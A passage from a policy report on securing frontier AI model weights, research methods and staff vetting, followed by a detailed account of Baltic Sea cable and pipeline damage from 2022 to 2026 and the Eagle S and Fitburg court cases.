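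A thief who took over the entire link would be easy to notice, because users would stop receiving answers. One who used only 1 per cent of a 320 Mbit/s link might escape notice but would need 29 days. Monitoring is therefore useful even where a strict limit is impractical. A thief might accept a compressed copy that works slightly less well but is half the size, which would halve all the times in the table. Some models are also smaller than the example. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a paper from the American AI research institute MIRI, describes the weights of the most advanced models as hundreds of gigabytes or more.

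The owner can reduce how much data the site needs to send. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests removing it before the answer leaves the enclave. If the reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the text, the busy site could run on 32 Mbit/s, and stealing the model would take almost three days. Dividing the users among ten sites with a tenth of the bandwidth each would help less, because a thief with access to all ten could take a different part of the model from each and still finish in seven hours.

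According to the standard, the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send. The standard is meant mainly for a company that uses its best model for its own research. To make stealing the model take a whole year, such a company would have to set the limit at about 0.25 Mbit/s, enough for about 60 simultaneous answers at 100 words a second each. That might be enough for a research team whose model sends out plans and results, but it would be far too little for a public chatbot. The isolated network also has no connection to the public, so a company that follows the standard can't sell online access to the protected model. It would have to run its commercial service elsewhere, with weaker protection and probably a different model.

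### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a narrower solution, a purpose-built SL5 site that only runs finished models. Data diodes, which physically limit data to one direction, connect the site's strictly separated parts. A hacker who sends commands through an inbound diode can't receive a reply by the same route, which makes the system very difficult to explore.

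Answers still have to reach users, so an outbound link needs its own protection. RAND wants engineers to formally verify the rules for passing data between parts of the site, which means proving mathematically that a design does exactly what its specification requires. Unlike ordinary testing, a proof covers every possible case. But it doesn't catch mistakes in the specification or show that the factory built the device correctly. Formal proofs are also practical only for fairly simple systems, which is one reason RAND leaves out every feature the site can do without.

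RAND concedes that the limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such sites for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a slide presentation co-written by a RAND researcher, reaches similar conclusions. It proposes custom equipment, very few people on site and a service whose users can tolerate delays and interruptions. It also argues that adding more controls to a general-purpose data centre brings only limited improvement.

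Researchers who train models need to change their software constantly, so RAND's fixed design would not suit them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* at least leaves room for experiments outside the enclaves. RAND's simpler site is better suited to running a finished model, because it has fewer parts that could contain a flaw. RAND says companies could build one today with proven technology, whereas the standard depends partly on chip features that do not yet exist. But RAND also recommends that detailed design and prototyping begin, so its claim has yet to be tested at a working site.

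### Encrypted computing

Encryption protects weights in storage or travelling over a network, but the chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during use too. It keeps the decrypted data in a closed-off part of the processor that the server's owner and administrators can't read, and produces cryptographic evidence of which program is running there. A white paper that Anthropic published with the security company Irregular explains how an AI service could use this to protect its users' data, its weights or both. A customer could then check the evidence instead of having to trust the data centre's owner.

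In late 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server's memory could defeat this protection on current Intel and AMD processors with inexpensive equipment, and could also forge the evidence that customers rely on. The companies replied that they had not designed these products to withstand physical attacks. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the threat models for commercial AI chips also exclude physical attacks, and parts of the protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor.

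Confidential computing is therefore useful against remote hackers and curious administrators, but not yet against a spy who can open the server. A company that rents space in a data centre still has to find out who can enter the hall and who watches them. The standard calls for future chips that control access to their own memory, encrypt the data they exchange and detect tampering. These features take years to develop, so AI companies need to agree on them with chip makers long before ordering the chips.

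### Why research methods are harder to protect

These defences do little to protect ideas in researchers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude in a July 2026 RAND report that research methods are much harder to contain than weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages, conversations and people's memories. The limit on outgoing data doesn't help either, because even at 1 Mbit/s a page of notes takes only about a fortieth of a second to send.

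A valuable idea can also be hard to protect because it is easy to explain. The attention mechanism, a technique central to modern language models, is simple enough to explain at a party. Workshop participants thought that even amateurs could exploit some common weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and talkative former employees. Companies should fix these first, because that costs far less than building a shielded room.

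Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing research into compartments, so that each person knows only what their work requires. At their second level, this just means sharing sensitive results with fewer teams. The third level adds formal lists of who may know what, and the fourth uses encryption to keep compartments apart. A planted employee is still hard to detect, but can steal only one compartment's secrets.

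At the highest level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This is a serious problem for AI research, because new ideas often come from combining work on different parts of a model. Suppose a company has ten teams that all exchange ideas. Splitting them into two compartments of five halves what one spy can learn, but only 20 of the 45 possible pairs of teams can still talk freely.

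Staff would also lose much of their freedom. The fourth level includes strict rules on foreign travel, reviews of what employees publish, reporting of personal relationships and remote work only from approved places. The fifth bans remote work on the protected methods and may require staff to live on site. In the workshop, supporters and critics of these measures generally agreed that the measures were very burdensome and the threat was real, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it. Such restrictions might be justified for a method that could give a state a lead of several years, but hardly for one that competitors will discover for themselves within weeks.

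### Vetting staff without suspecting whole nationalities

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sorts jobs into five levels by how much access they give to weights and critical systems. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one American officials complete for a security clearance. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews the applicant and people who know them. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level and above must report foreign contacts, and those at the fifth must also accept restrictions on later employment.

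This could be very expensive. Only people at the fifth level may enter a protected area without an escort, and every workstation on the isolated network must be in one. As the draft stands, a company with 1,000 researchers on the network would have to clear nearly all of them to the highest level or escort them at their desks. The two-person rule adds to the cost by doubling the number of people needed to staff a technician's post day and night.

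Even a company that checks its staff thoroughly can't see intelligence files or most government records. According to the draft, companies may not be able to vet staff well enough for SL5 without government help. Privacy laws also limit these checks, notably in California, where many AI companies are based, and in Illinois. Constant monitoring may drive away good researchers or create the resentment that makes some people willing to betray an employer.

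Excluding people from rival countries, as some security planners propose, would be unfair and inefficient, even though a government can threaten an employee's relatives at home. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 1,000 of them from a rival state, and five employees are spies, four of them from that state. Dismissing everyone from that state would remove a fifth of the staff, including 996 innocent people, and still leave one spy in place. A foreign service could also get around the rule by recruiting locals, as the Soviet Union did with Aldrich Ames at the CIA.

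The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018, brought several cases against academics that later collapsed. The department ended it in 2022 after complaints that it had made scientists of Chinese descent feel like suspects. Many AI researchers in the United States were born in China, and some of those who leave would take their knowledge to a competitor.

Checks are fairer, and probably more effective, when they are based on the access a job gives and the pressures a particular person faces. An employee with family in an authoritarian state may need a confidential way to report threats and an assurance that they will not lose their job for doing so. The draft does not yet say how to vet non-Americans to an equivalent standard, and their foreign records may be impossible to verify. A gap in someone's records is not evidence of disloyalty, so the company can start them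 with less access and widen it as it gets to know them. Two-person rules, compartmented access and limits on outgoing data also work without anyone having to identify a spy first.

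## What happened to cables in the Baltic Sea, 2022 to 2026

A company can protect its chips with fire-resistant walls and its model weights with an isolated network, but it can't fence off the undersea cables that carry its traffic. In northern Europe, many of those cables cross the Baltic Sea. Explosions ruptured gas pipelines there in September 2022. Over the next three and a half years, another pipeline and a power cable were damaged, and telecom cables had 14 publicly reported faults. Dragged anchors caused some of this damage, and the causes of the rest are unidentified.

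The table lists the incidents in order. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Date | Ship | Anchor dragged | What failed | Time out of service | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2022 | None (explosives) | – | Three of the four Nord Stream gas pipelines | Not delivering gas when they broke | No sudden loss of supply |
| 7–8 October 2023 | NewNew Polar Bear | – | Balticconnector gas pipeline; telecom cables from Estonia to Finland and Sweden | Pipeline: about six months | Finland imported gas by ship instead |
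| 17–18 November 2024 | Yi Peng 3 (suspected) | About 200 km, if one drag cut both | BCS East-West and C-Lion1 telecom cables | C-Lion1: 10 days | Traffic moved to other cables |
| 25 December 2024 | Eagle S | About 90 km | Estlink 2 power cable; four telecom cables | Estlink 2: 177 days; C-Lion1: under two weeks | Small changes in electricity prices; minor telecom effects |
| 26 January 2025 | Vezhen (Latvian cable); none named for C-Lion1 | – | Latvia–Gotland telecom cable; C-Lion1, probably the same day | C-Lion1 kept working | No effect on C-Lion1's traffic |
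| 30 December 2025 | None named | – | Estonia–Sweden telecom cable | – | – |
| 31 December 2025 | Fitburg | About 130 km | Two Finland–Estonia telecom cables | – | Elisa, the owner of one, kept its services running |
| 2 January 2026 | None identified | – | Lithuania–Latvia telecom cable | – | No effect on Latvian users |

### Nord Stream and Balticconnector

In September 2022, Swedish seismologists recorded several underwater blasts, some 17 hours apart, at the Nord Stream gas pipelines off the Danish island of Bornholm, according to a Reuters timeline in gCaptain (2025). Swedish investigators found traces of explosives on objects from the site. Nord Stream is therefore the only case in the table where physical evidence from the site is enough to prove an attack.

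Russia had stopped deliveries through Nord Stream 1 some weeks before the blasts, and Nord Stream 2 had never opened. Reuters therefore overstates the immediate effect of the blasts when it writes that they largely cut Russian gas off from Europe. They removed the option of using the pipelines again soon. The blasts are also a poor guide to the later incidents, none of which is known to have involved explosives.

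The first of those came a year later. Finnish investigators found that the NewNew Polar Bear, a Chinese container ship sailing under the Hong Kong flag, had severed the Balticconnector gas pipeline with its anchor early on 8 October 2023. Estonian police suspect that the ship had already damaged telecom cables from Estonia to Finland and Sweden on its way to the pipeline, which would mean it damaged all three links within about a day. The cable to Sweden broke only partly.

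Balticconnector reopened in April 2024. Finland got through the winter without the pipeline because it had a second source of gas on a different route, a terminal for liquefied gas delivered by ship.

### Two cables in 18 hours

At about 8 a.m. GMT on 17 November 2024, BCS East-West, a 218-kilometre cable between Lithuania and the Swedish island of Gotland, stopped working. C-Lion1, the cable between Finland and Germany, failed at about 2 a.m. the next day. Yi Peng 3, a Chinese bulk carrier, had left the Russian port of Ust-Luga on 15 November, and Reuters found from ship-tracking data that it was at the site of each break when it happened.

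The breaks were roughly 200 kilometres apart. A ship that covered this distance in 18 hours averaged about 11 kilometres an hour, or 6 knots, around half the usual speed of a bulk carrier. Dragging an anchor would lower a ship's average speed, but so would a stop or a detour. The average speed therefore doesn't prove that one long drag cut both cables.

The Lithuanian cable carried a third of the country's internet traffic, according to Capacity Media's *Fears of Russian sabotage as submarine cables in Baltic Sea severed*. To take over all of it, the remaining links would have had to carry 50 per cent more traffic than before. Lithuania stayed online, but a country whose other links were already two-thirds full would have had no spare capacity for a second break.

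C-Lion1 was out of service for ten days, according to Euromaidan Press' *Finland-Germany submarine cable damaged again in Baltic Sea in possible sabotage act*. It is the only direct cable between Finland and Germany, so during the outage all traffic between them had to go through other countries, such as Sweden.

### Five cables on Christmas Day

The best-documented incident involved the Eagle S, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands. It was sailing from Ust-Luga towards the Mediterranean on 25 December 2024 when its port-side anchor, which weighed more than ten tonnes, fell to the seabed. The ship dragged the anchor for about 90 kilometres. The *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025) sets out when the anchor reached each cable. The court dismissed the charges against three officers for lack of jurisdiction.

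| Finnish time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:26 | Anchor hits Estlink 2 |
| 18:04 | Anchor hits a telecom cable belonging to Elisa, a Finnish operator |
| 18:31 | Anchor hits the CITIC telecom cable |
| 18:40 | Anchor hits a second Elisa cable |
| 18:44 | Anchor hits C-Lion1 |
| About 18:50 | Crew raises the chain on the orders of Finnish authorities |

The ship covered 90 kilometres in about six and a half hours, an average of 14 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the four telecom cables lay within about 9 kilometres of each other along its path, and the last two were less than a kilometre apart, though these distances are estimates because the ship's speed varied. A customer who had bought capacity on two or three of these cables as a precaution could have lost all of it within 40 minutes.

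The anchor broke off while the crew was raising the chain, and investigators later found it on the seabed. The court accepted that the ship would very likely have damaged more cables if the authorities had not intervened.

Estlink 2 can carry 650 megawatts, which is less than the computing equipment at the largest AI campuses can draw. A senior lawyer at Fingrid, Finland's grid operator, compared losing the cable to losing a nuclear power station. She had also told investigators that the break did not endanger Finland's electricity supply, because the grid is built to withstand isolated failures. The grid kept working but had less in reserve if something else failed.

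When the cable broke, it was carrying electricity from Finland to Estonia, so Finland kept power it would otherwise have exported. Finland's Energy Authority estimated that prices fell slightly in Finland and may have risen in Estonia. It said that if other large power stations or links had also failed on a very cold, windless day, Fingrid would have started its reserve power stations and, as a last resort, had local companies cut off some customers for a few hours at a time. A data centre with working diesel generators should be able to get through a cut of that length.

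Telecom users noticed even less. Elisa lost three international connections but told the court that the effect on customers was negligible. The day after the break, however, it had warned that businesses using the damaged cables directly might have had problems. An AI company that rents capacity on a particular cable is one of these direct users and has to arrange its own second route in advance, whereas a telephone company can reroute a household's traffic without the household knowing.

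Cinia, which operates C-Lion1, also reported only minor effects, and had repaired the cable by 7 January. Its representative told the court that the break put at risk services that need a constant connection, such as share trading. He added that several simultaneous failures could have stopped internet services with servers abroad from working in Finland.

### Damage that did not stop the traffic

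On 26 January 2025 a cable between Latvia and Gotland failed. Sweden seized the Vezhen, a bulk carrier registered in Malta. Its Bulgarian owner said the anchor had dropped in high winds and might have hit the cable. A Swedish prosecutor later ruled the break was an accident.

The following month, Cinia noticed a problem on C-Lion1 near Gotland. Baird Maritime's *Summary of suspected underwater cable/pipeline sabotage incidents in the Baltic Sea* reports that Cinia thought the damage might also date from 26 January. If so, C-Lion1 had been damaged three times in ten weeks, and the third case went unreported for more than three weeks.

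Accounts of the severity of the damage differ. Euromaidan Press cites the Swedish coast guard as saying the cable had been severed. But Cinia, the cable's operator, said traffic was flowing normally, according to The Moscow Times' *Swedish Police Investigate New Baltic Sea Cable Damage* (2025). Cinia's account is more convincing, because a severed cable can't carry traffic past the break, and Cinia could see whether data was arriving. An anchor can crush or scrape a cable's protective layers without breaking the glass fibres inside. Such damage may weaken the cable, but a record based only on outages will miss it.

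### The Fitburg and the New Year faults

On 30 December 2025 the Fitburg, a cargo ship registered in St Vincent and the Grenadines, left St Petersburg for Haifa, Israel, with its anchor raised. By the next morning it was dragging the anchor through the Gulf of Finland, and continued for about 130 kilometres. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026), a Finnish report on the later trial, says the track on the seabed reached back to the edge of Russian waters.

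The chain and the anchor's central bar, or shank, crossed nine telecom and power cables and a gas pipeline. They damaged two telecom cables, one owned by Elisa and the other by the Swedish company Arelion. According to Via Baltica's *Estonia*, both breaks were in Estonia's exclusive economic zone, where Estonia has rights over resources but limited power over foreign ships. The Helsinki court attributed the survival of the other eight lines to chance. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian captain among 2 crew found guilty by Finnish court* (2026) reports that the court convicted the captain and the boatswain in November 2026.

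The court also ordered the two men to pay about €1.9 million in compensation, according to PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage* (2026). Demokraatti reports that this covers inspecting and repairing the cables and the pipeline. Even a near miss can therefore be expensive, because the owner of a line that still works has to check whether an anchor has weakened it.

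Two other faults occurred within days. Arelion's cable between Estonia and Sweden stopped working on 30 December, according to Malay Mail's *Baltic Sea cable sabotage timeline* (2026), but the court did not include it in the damage it attributed to the Fitburg. On 2 January, another Arelion cable was damaged between Šventoji in Lithuania and Liepāja in Latvia, which are about 65 kilometres apart. Sytas (2026), in *Latvia Police Board Vessel After Baltic Sea Telecom Cable Breach*, reports that the break was near Liepāja and that the Latvian prime minister said users there were unaffected.

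Latvian police boarded a ship in Liepāja's port but said on 5 January that they had found no link between the ship and the damage. Lithuania's crisis centre thought it was too early to say whether Russia was involved, according to Space War's *Lithuania assessing damage to undersea telecom cable to Latvia*. Three incidents were reported in four days, but only the Fitburg's two cables have a documented common cause.

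### How often cables break anyway

Ships were breaking cables long before 2022. The industry counts between 150 and 200 faults a year on undersea telecom cables worldwide, most of them caused by fishing gear and anchors. With about 600 cable systems in service, the average system has a fault every three or four years. Faults are more frequent on long cables in shallow, busy water, and a short cable in a quiet place may go decades without one.

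At this rate, the world would have had about 340 to 450 faults from October 2023 to the start of January 2026. The 14 telecom faults in the Baltic table would be 3 or 4 per cent of that total. That is a large share for such a small sea, but the Baltic also has unusually many cables and ships.

These figures can't be used to tell whether damage in the Baltic has become more common, because the table contains only faults that became public. Before 2022, a telecom company could repair a broken cable without attracting much attention outside the industry. Measuring the change would require operators' repair records from before and after 2022, counted in the same way. There were also fewer separate events than faults, because the Eagle S accounts for four of the 14 faults and the Fitburg for two.

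Ships severed the power cable between Sweden and the Danish island of Bornholm in October 2004, January 2010, January 2013 and February 2022, on average about once every six years. A tug towing a coal barge may have caused the first break. The owner received compensation after the third. The fourth happened when the anchor of a tanker, the Samus Swan, caught the cable. It came seven months before the Nord Stream explosions but got far less attention than similar damage did two years later.

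Bornholm can run on its own generators when the cable fails, so its residents are somewhat used to managing without it. Similar accidents have damaged other power cables in the region. In February 2012 a ship's anchor damaged Fenno-Skan 2, which links Finland and Sweden, and the break kept electricity prices in Finland clearly above those in the other Nordic countries.

### Shallow water and crossing routes

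The Baltic is only about 55 metres deep on average, and a large ship typically carries several hundred metres of chain for each anchor. Across most of the sea, an anchor that falls by accident will reach the bottom and can drag along it for hours. In the middle of the Atlantic, the same anchor would hang thousands of metres above the seabed, where it couldn't touch a cable.

The shape of the Gulf of Finland makes this worse. Ships from St Petersburg and Ust-Luga sail west along the gulf to reach the open sea, while most of the cables and pipelines cross it from north to south between Finland and Estonia. A ship bound for the Atlantic therefore has to pass over nearly all of them. The Fitburg crossed ten lines in 130 kilometres.

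Two cables in the gulf may have different owners, repair contracts and landing stations, and an ordinary fault in one will leave the other working. But a ship dragging its anchor along the gulf can cut both. If the cables are 10 kilometres apart and the ship is moving at 14 kilometres an hour, both can fail within 43 minutes. Moving one of them another 10 kilometres along the gulf would delay the second break but not prevent it. A path that avoids the gulf, such as an overland route through northern Sweden, gives much better protection.

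A dragged anchor does not damage every cable it crosses. The Fitburg crossed ten lines and damaged two. If every crossing carried an independent one in five chance of damage, a ship that dragged its anchor over ten lines would leave them all intact about one time in nine. This is only an illustration, because one voyage is too little evidence for a reliable rate, and the risk also depends on the anchor's weight and how deeply each line is buried. But it suggests that some ships have dragged their anchors across Baltic cables without anyone noticing.

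C-Lion1 is also at risk because it runs mostly along the length of the Baltic and so passes under many shipping routes. In December 2024 it was the last of five cables that the Eagle S hit in the Gulf of Finland, and a month later it was probably damaged near Gotland. The two sites are hundreds of kilometres apart, so extra protection on one stretch would not have prevented both incidents.

### Telecom repairs in weeks, power repairs in months

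The length of an outage depends much more on the type of line than on what broke it.

| Line and date of failure | Cause | Time out of service |
|---|---|---|
| C-Lion1, November 2024 | Cut, with a ship suspected | 10 days |
| C-Lion1, December 2024 | Dragged anchor | At most 13 days |
| Fenno-Skan 2, February 2012 | Anchor | 68 days |
| Estlink 2, December 2024 | Dragged anchor | 177 days |
| Balticconnector, October 2023 | Dragged anchor | About six months |
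| Estlink 2, January 2024 | Technical fault | 222 days |

The dates for Fenno-Skan 2 come from Fingrid's *Fenno-Skan 2 back in use*. The long Estlink 2 outage that began in January 2024 was due to a technical fault, according to The Star's *Finland-Estonia power cable ready to resume operations after repairs* (2024), and involved no ship. The same article reports that the outage raised prices in Estonia and lowered them in Finland. Crews had to replace more than 300 metres of cable, and according to Fingrid's *The EstLink 2 electricity interconnector between Finland and Estonia returns*, the location of the fault made the work difficult.

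The cable had been working again for less than four months when the Eagle S hit it. Between 26 January 2024 and 20 June 2025 it was out of service for 399 of 511 days, and the technical fault caused more than half of that downtime. Anyone who plans only for sabotage will underestimate how often a link like this is unavailable.

Much of the time in the second repair passed before the main work began. Within a day, engineers had traced the fault to the undersea part of the link, which makes up 145 of its 170 kilometres, and Fingrid's *Fault in the EstLink 2 Electricity Transmission Connection Between Finland and Estonia* (2024) already predicted a repair of several months. Crews did preliminary work in February and April, but the main repair did not begin until May, according to Fingrid's *Repair work on the electricity transmission link between Finland and Estonia* (2025).

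Once they started, the crews worked faster than planned. They cut out the damaged section and joined in about a kilometre of spare cable, according to ERR News' *Estlink 2 power cable to resume service in late June*. In mid-April Fingrid expected the link to return on 15 July, but it returned on 20 June, according to Fingrid's *EstLink 2 electricity transmission link returns to commercial use* (2025). The main work at sea therefore took less than two months, after a wait of more than four months.

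A power cable is also far more expensive to repair. Fingrid and Elering, its Estonian counterpart, claimed €55.3 million for repairing Estlink 2 and another €50 million for lost earnings. Elisa claimed about €287,000 for its telecom cables, which were damaged on the same day.

These differences matter more to a data centre's owner than the total number of incidents. A telecom cable that has a fault every three years and takes ten days to repair is out of service less than 1 per cent of the time. A power cable cut by ships as often as Bornholm's, and taking as long to repair as Estlink 2 did in 2025, would be out about 8 per cent of the time. The owner of a data centre near the Baltic can plan for two or three weeks without a particular telecom cable. If the local grid relies on imported electricity, the owner should plan for half a year without the power cable, possibly including a whole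 winter.

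## Judging whether cable damage was accident or sabotage

A trail on the seabed shows that a ship dragged its anchor, but not why the anchor was down. It may have come loose in a storm without the crew noticing. The crew may have noticed and kept sailing, perhaps to avoid delay or blame. Or somebody may have lowered it to cut a cable, on their own initiative or on a government's orders. Journalists and politicians tend to reduce these possibilities to accident or sabotage, but a court can convict a crew that knowingly dragged an anchor without deciding whether anyone ordered it.

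### The case for sabotage

Between October 2023 and December 2025, investigators suspected ships in five events. Three came within ten weeks, from 17 November 2024 to 26 January 2025. Western officials have also blamed Russia for about 200 incidents of sabotage and other hostile activity across Europe since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to an Associated Press count in the Los Angeles Times. Many of these accusations have not been tested in court. But if even some are correct, Russia was willing to carry out deniable attacks in Europe at the time the cables broke.

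The ships' routes also raised suspicion, because the Yi Peng 3, the Eagle S and the Fitburg had all sailed from Russian ports. The Eagle S belonged to Russia's "shadow fleet", a group of up to 1,000 ageing ships that have obscure owners and carry sanctioned Russian goods. A state could use such a ship to hide its part in an attack, because investigators struggle to establish who controls it.

The length of the drags is harder to reconcile with an accident. The Eagle S dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres and the Fitburg for about 130, which took hours. A heavy anchor on the seabed slows a ship and strains its engine. According to The Moscow Times' *Finland Dismisses Case Over Baltic Cable Cuts* (2025), a prosecutor at the Eagle S trial asked whether it was really possible that no one had noticed. Both ships also kept going after Finnish authorities contacted them. This makes it harder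 to believe that the crews knew nothing, though people hiding a mistake might do the same.

### The case for accident

Ships regularly break cables by accident, so some breaks will come close together by chance. If five events fell at random over the 27 months in question, there would be about a one in six chance of three coming within ten weeks of each other. This calculation doesn't explain why there were five events.

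Winter weather may explain part of the pattern. All five events happened between October and January. Ships had earlier damaged the Bornholm and Fenno-Skan 2 power cables, also in the months from October to February, before anyone suspected a campaign. Storms can shake an anchor loose and make it harder for a crew to tell the pull of an anchor from the effect of wind and waves. Ordinary accidents are enough to explain the winter timing, although a saboteur might also choose bad weather as cover.

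A ship's departure from a Russian port is weaker evidence of sabotage than it seems. A large share of the ships that sail the length of the Gulf of Finland use Russian ports, so many ships that damage cables through carelessness will also have sailed from one. The Vezhen, for example, had left the Russian port of Ust-Luga before it damaged the Latvian cable in January 2025. Swedish investigators held the ship for about a week before the prosecutor ruled out sabotage and blamed a combination of bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship. This finding deserves considerable weight because the Swedes could inspect the ship and question the crew themselves.

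Long anchor drags are also more likely to become known than short ones, because a ship that drags its anchor for 100 kilometres along the gulf will cross many cables, while one that drags it for 2 kilometres will probably miss them all. The known cases would therefore include unusually long drags even if every case were an accident.

Poor maintenance makes accidents more likely, especially in the shadow fleet. Finland held the Eagle S until March 2025 for safety violations, according to The Maritime Executive's *Helsinki Court Dismisses Charges in Case of Cable Damage* (2025). Its officers could have failed to secure the anchor and then not recognised what was slowing the ship.

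Officials from several countries on the North and Baltic Seas told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that their governments were increasingly confident that the cable breaks were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them (Martin, 2026, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*). American and European officials had told the Washington Post much the same in January 2025, citing intercepted communications among other evidence.

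Intelligence services may know things that courts and journalists do not, so their view deserves some weight. But outsiders can't check it, and a government that wants to avoid a confrontation with Russia has a reason to prefer the conclusion that the damage was accidental. Pekka Toveri, a former head of Finnish military intelligence, rejected the officials' view in January 2025, arguing that deniability is the whole point of such operations. His argument explains why investigators might fail to find proof of an attack, but it isn't proof itself and would apply equally to a real accident.

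### What Sweden and China found

Sweden got much less access to the Yi Peng 3 than to the Vezhen. The Chinese ship anchored outside territorial waters between Denmark and Sweden in November 2024 and stayed about a month. In December, China let Swedish, Danish, Finnish and German representatives on board, but Chinese officials led the inspection and did not let the Swedish prosecutor investigate on the ship.

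In April 2025 the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority reported that it could not determine whether somebody had dropped the anchor on purpose or it had come loose because the crew had not secured it properly. Its investigators had seen only limited evidence.

Finland and Estonia had to rely on Chinese and Hong Kong officials for much of the investigation into the NewNew Polar Bear. In August 2024, China told them that the ship had damaged the Balticconnector pipeline by accident in a storm. Officials in both countries wanted to see the evidence, and Estonia's defence minister said he found the explanation hard to believe. In May 2025, 19 months after the damage, Hong Kong prosecutors charged the captain with criminal damage. They had the authority because the ship sailed under Hong Kong's flag.

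### Why the law of the sea makes prosecution hard

A coastal state has broad powers over ships in its territorial waters, which can extend 12 nautical miles from the coast. Its exclusive economic zone (EEZ) can extend 200 nautical miles, but foreign ships can sail freely there. Finland and Estonia limit their territorial waters in the middle of the Gulf of Finland to leave a corridor of EEZ between them, and many of the cables cross this corridor.

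Outside territorial waters, a ship is mainly under the authority of its flag state, the country where it is registered. Article 97 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) sets rules for accidents. If a collision or "any other incident of navigation" leads to criminal charges against a captain or crew member, only the flag state or the person's own country may prosecute, and only the flag state may detain the ship, even to investigate. *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, explains that Article 58 extends these rules from the high seas to exclusive economic zones (EEZs).

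The rule goes back to a 1926 collision between a French steamer, the Lotus, and a Turkish ship, in which eight Turks died. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, and the international court in The Hague allowed it because the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship. Shipping countries feared that their sailors could face trial in any port after an accident, so they later agreed treaties that reversed the result. They were thinking mainly of collisions, and the text of Article 97 leaves open whether damage to a cable is an incident of navigation.

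Article 113 requires every state to make it a crime for its own ships or citizens to break a cable deliberately or through serious negligence. But this again leaves prosecution to the flag state, which may be far away, have no interest in the cable and earn money from registering ships. The Eagle S sailed under the flag of the Cook Islands, a Pacific country with about 15,000 inhabitants.

### The Eagle S case

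Finnish prosecutors charged the captain and two senior officers of the Eagle S in August 2025. The prosecutors argued that the officers knew, or should have known, how badly maintained the ship was, and that they failed to investigate when its speed and engine revolutions dropped. The prosecution admitted it had no proof that anyone had tampered with the anchor's fastening, according to Lloyd's List's *Finnish prosecutor demands prison sentences for Eagle S officers*. The trial did not consider whether Russia was responsible.

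The defence called the damage an accident and, according to The Maritime Executive's *Finnish prosecutors demand jail time for captain officers of shadow tanker*, suggested that a broken safety pin had released the anchor. The captain said that no alarm had sounded and that the officers had not felt any change in the ship. The ship had also stopped around midday with engine trouble in heavy weather, which gave the crew another possible explanation for the loss of speed.

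Some evidence that could have settled the question was missing. The voyage data recorder, which should store information such as the ship's course, speed and bridge conversations, was not working. The ship's manager also allegedly told the captain to destroy messages and withhold information from investigators. If true, this would suggest that the manager had something to hide, but that could have been poor maintenance or sanctions-breaking as easily as sabotage.

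The accounts of the charges seem to conflict on intent. The charge was that the officers "intentionally damaged property", in the translation of the judgment published by the Council of the EU. But according to The Maritime Executive, the court observed that nobody had accused them of damaging the five cables intentionally. This is probably because intent in Finnish law covers results that a person regards as certain or quite probable, as well as results they want. An officer who knows the anchor is down and sails on over cables can therefore intend the damage in the legal sense without wanting it.

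On 3 October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case against three officers of the tanker Eagle S. It found that the anchor's securing mechanism had failed, and it classified the episode as an incident of navigation. Therefore only the Cook Islands, where the ship was registered, and Georgia and India, the officers' home countries, could prosecute. The court also found that the effects on Finland's energy supply and telecommunications were not serious enough for the main offence. It did not acquit the officers, who had been free to leave Finland since September.

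Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law at Åbo Akademi University, warned that ships could now keep breaking cables without consequences if their flag states did not care. The prosecutors and the owners of Estlink 2 appealed.

The Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the dismissal on 27 August 2026. It reasoned that Finnish law could treat the offence as committed in Finland because the damage had its effects there, even though the ship was outside Finnish territorial waters. Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Hovioikeus kumosi käräjäoikeuden päätöksen* quotes the court's view that this follows the territorial principle, which international law generally recognises.

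The court then considered whether Article 97 prevented a Finnish trial. It accepted that the anchor's initial fall could have been an accident. But at 3:20 p.m. Finnish authorities contacted the ship, and the crew falsely replied that both anchors were up and secure. The ship then dragged its anchor for more than three hours and hit four more cables. In the court's view, the crew's conduct after the call meant that this was no longer an incident of navigation, so Article 97 did not apply.

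The entire drag was about 90 kilometres long. Martin gives that figure as the distance the ship sailed after the call, but at its average speed the ship would have covered roughly half of it between the call and the raising of the chain.

This reasoning may cause trouble for prosecutors at a new trial. The anchor hit Estlink 2, by far the most expensive of the five cables to repair, at 12:26 p.m., almost three hours before the call. If the episode became a crime only after the false reply, a court might hold the officers responsible for the four telecom cables but treat the damage to Estlink 2 as an accident. Prosecutors would therefore have to show that the officers already knew about the anchor when it hit Estlink 2. Fingrid and Elering's claim for about €105 million could depend on that proof.

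Finland's Supreme Court has been asked to rule on jurisdiction, according to Cedar News' *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026), which summarises a Finnish newspaper report and does not name the applicant. Dagens PS's *Rättegång efter kabelsabotage* also reports the request but describes Finland's jurisdiction as settled. That is premature, because the Supreme Court can still agree to hear the case and overturn the decision.

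Even if Finland wins, the officers may never face a new trial. They have left the country and are unlikely to return voluntarily, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court*. The ruling has mattered more in the Fitburg case, where the trial began 12 days later and the captain and boatswain were still in Finland.

### The Fitburg verdict

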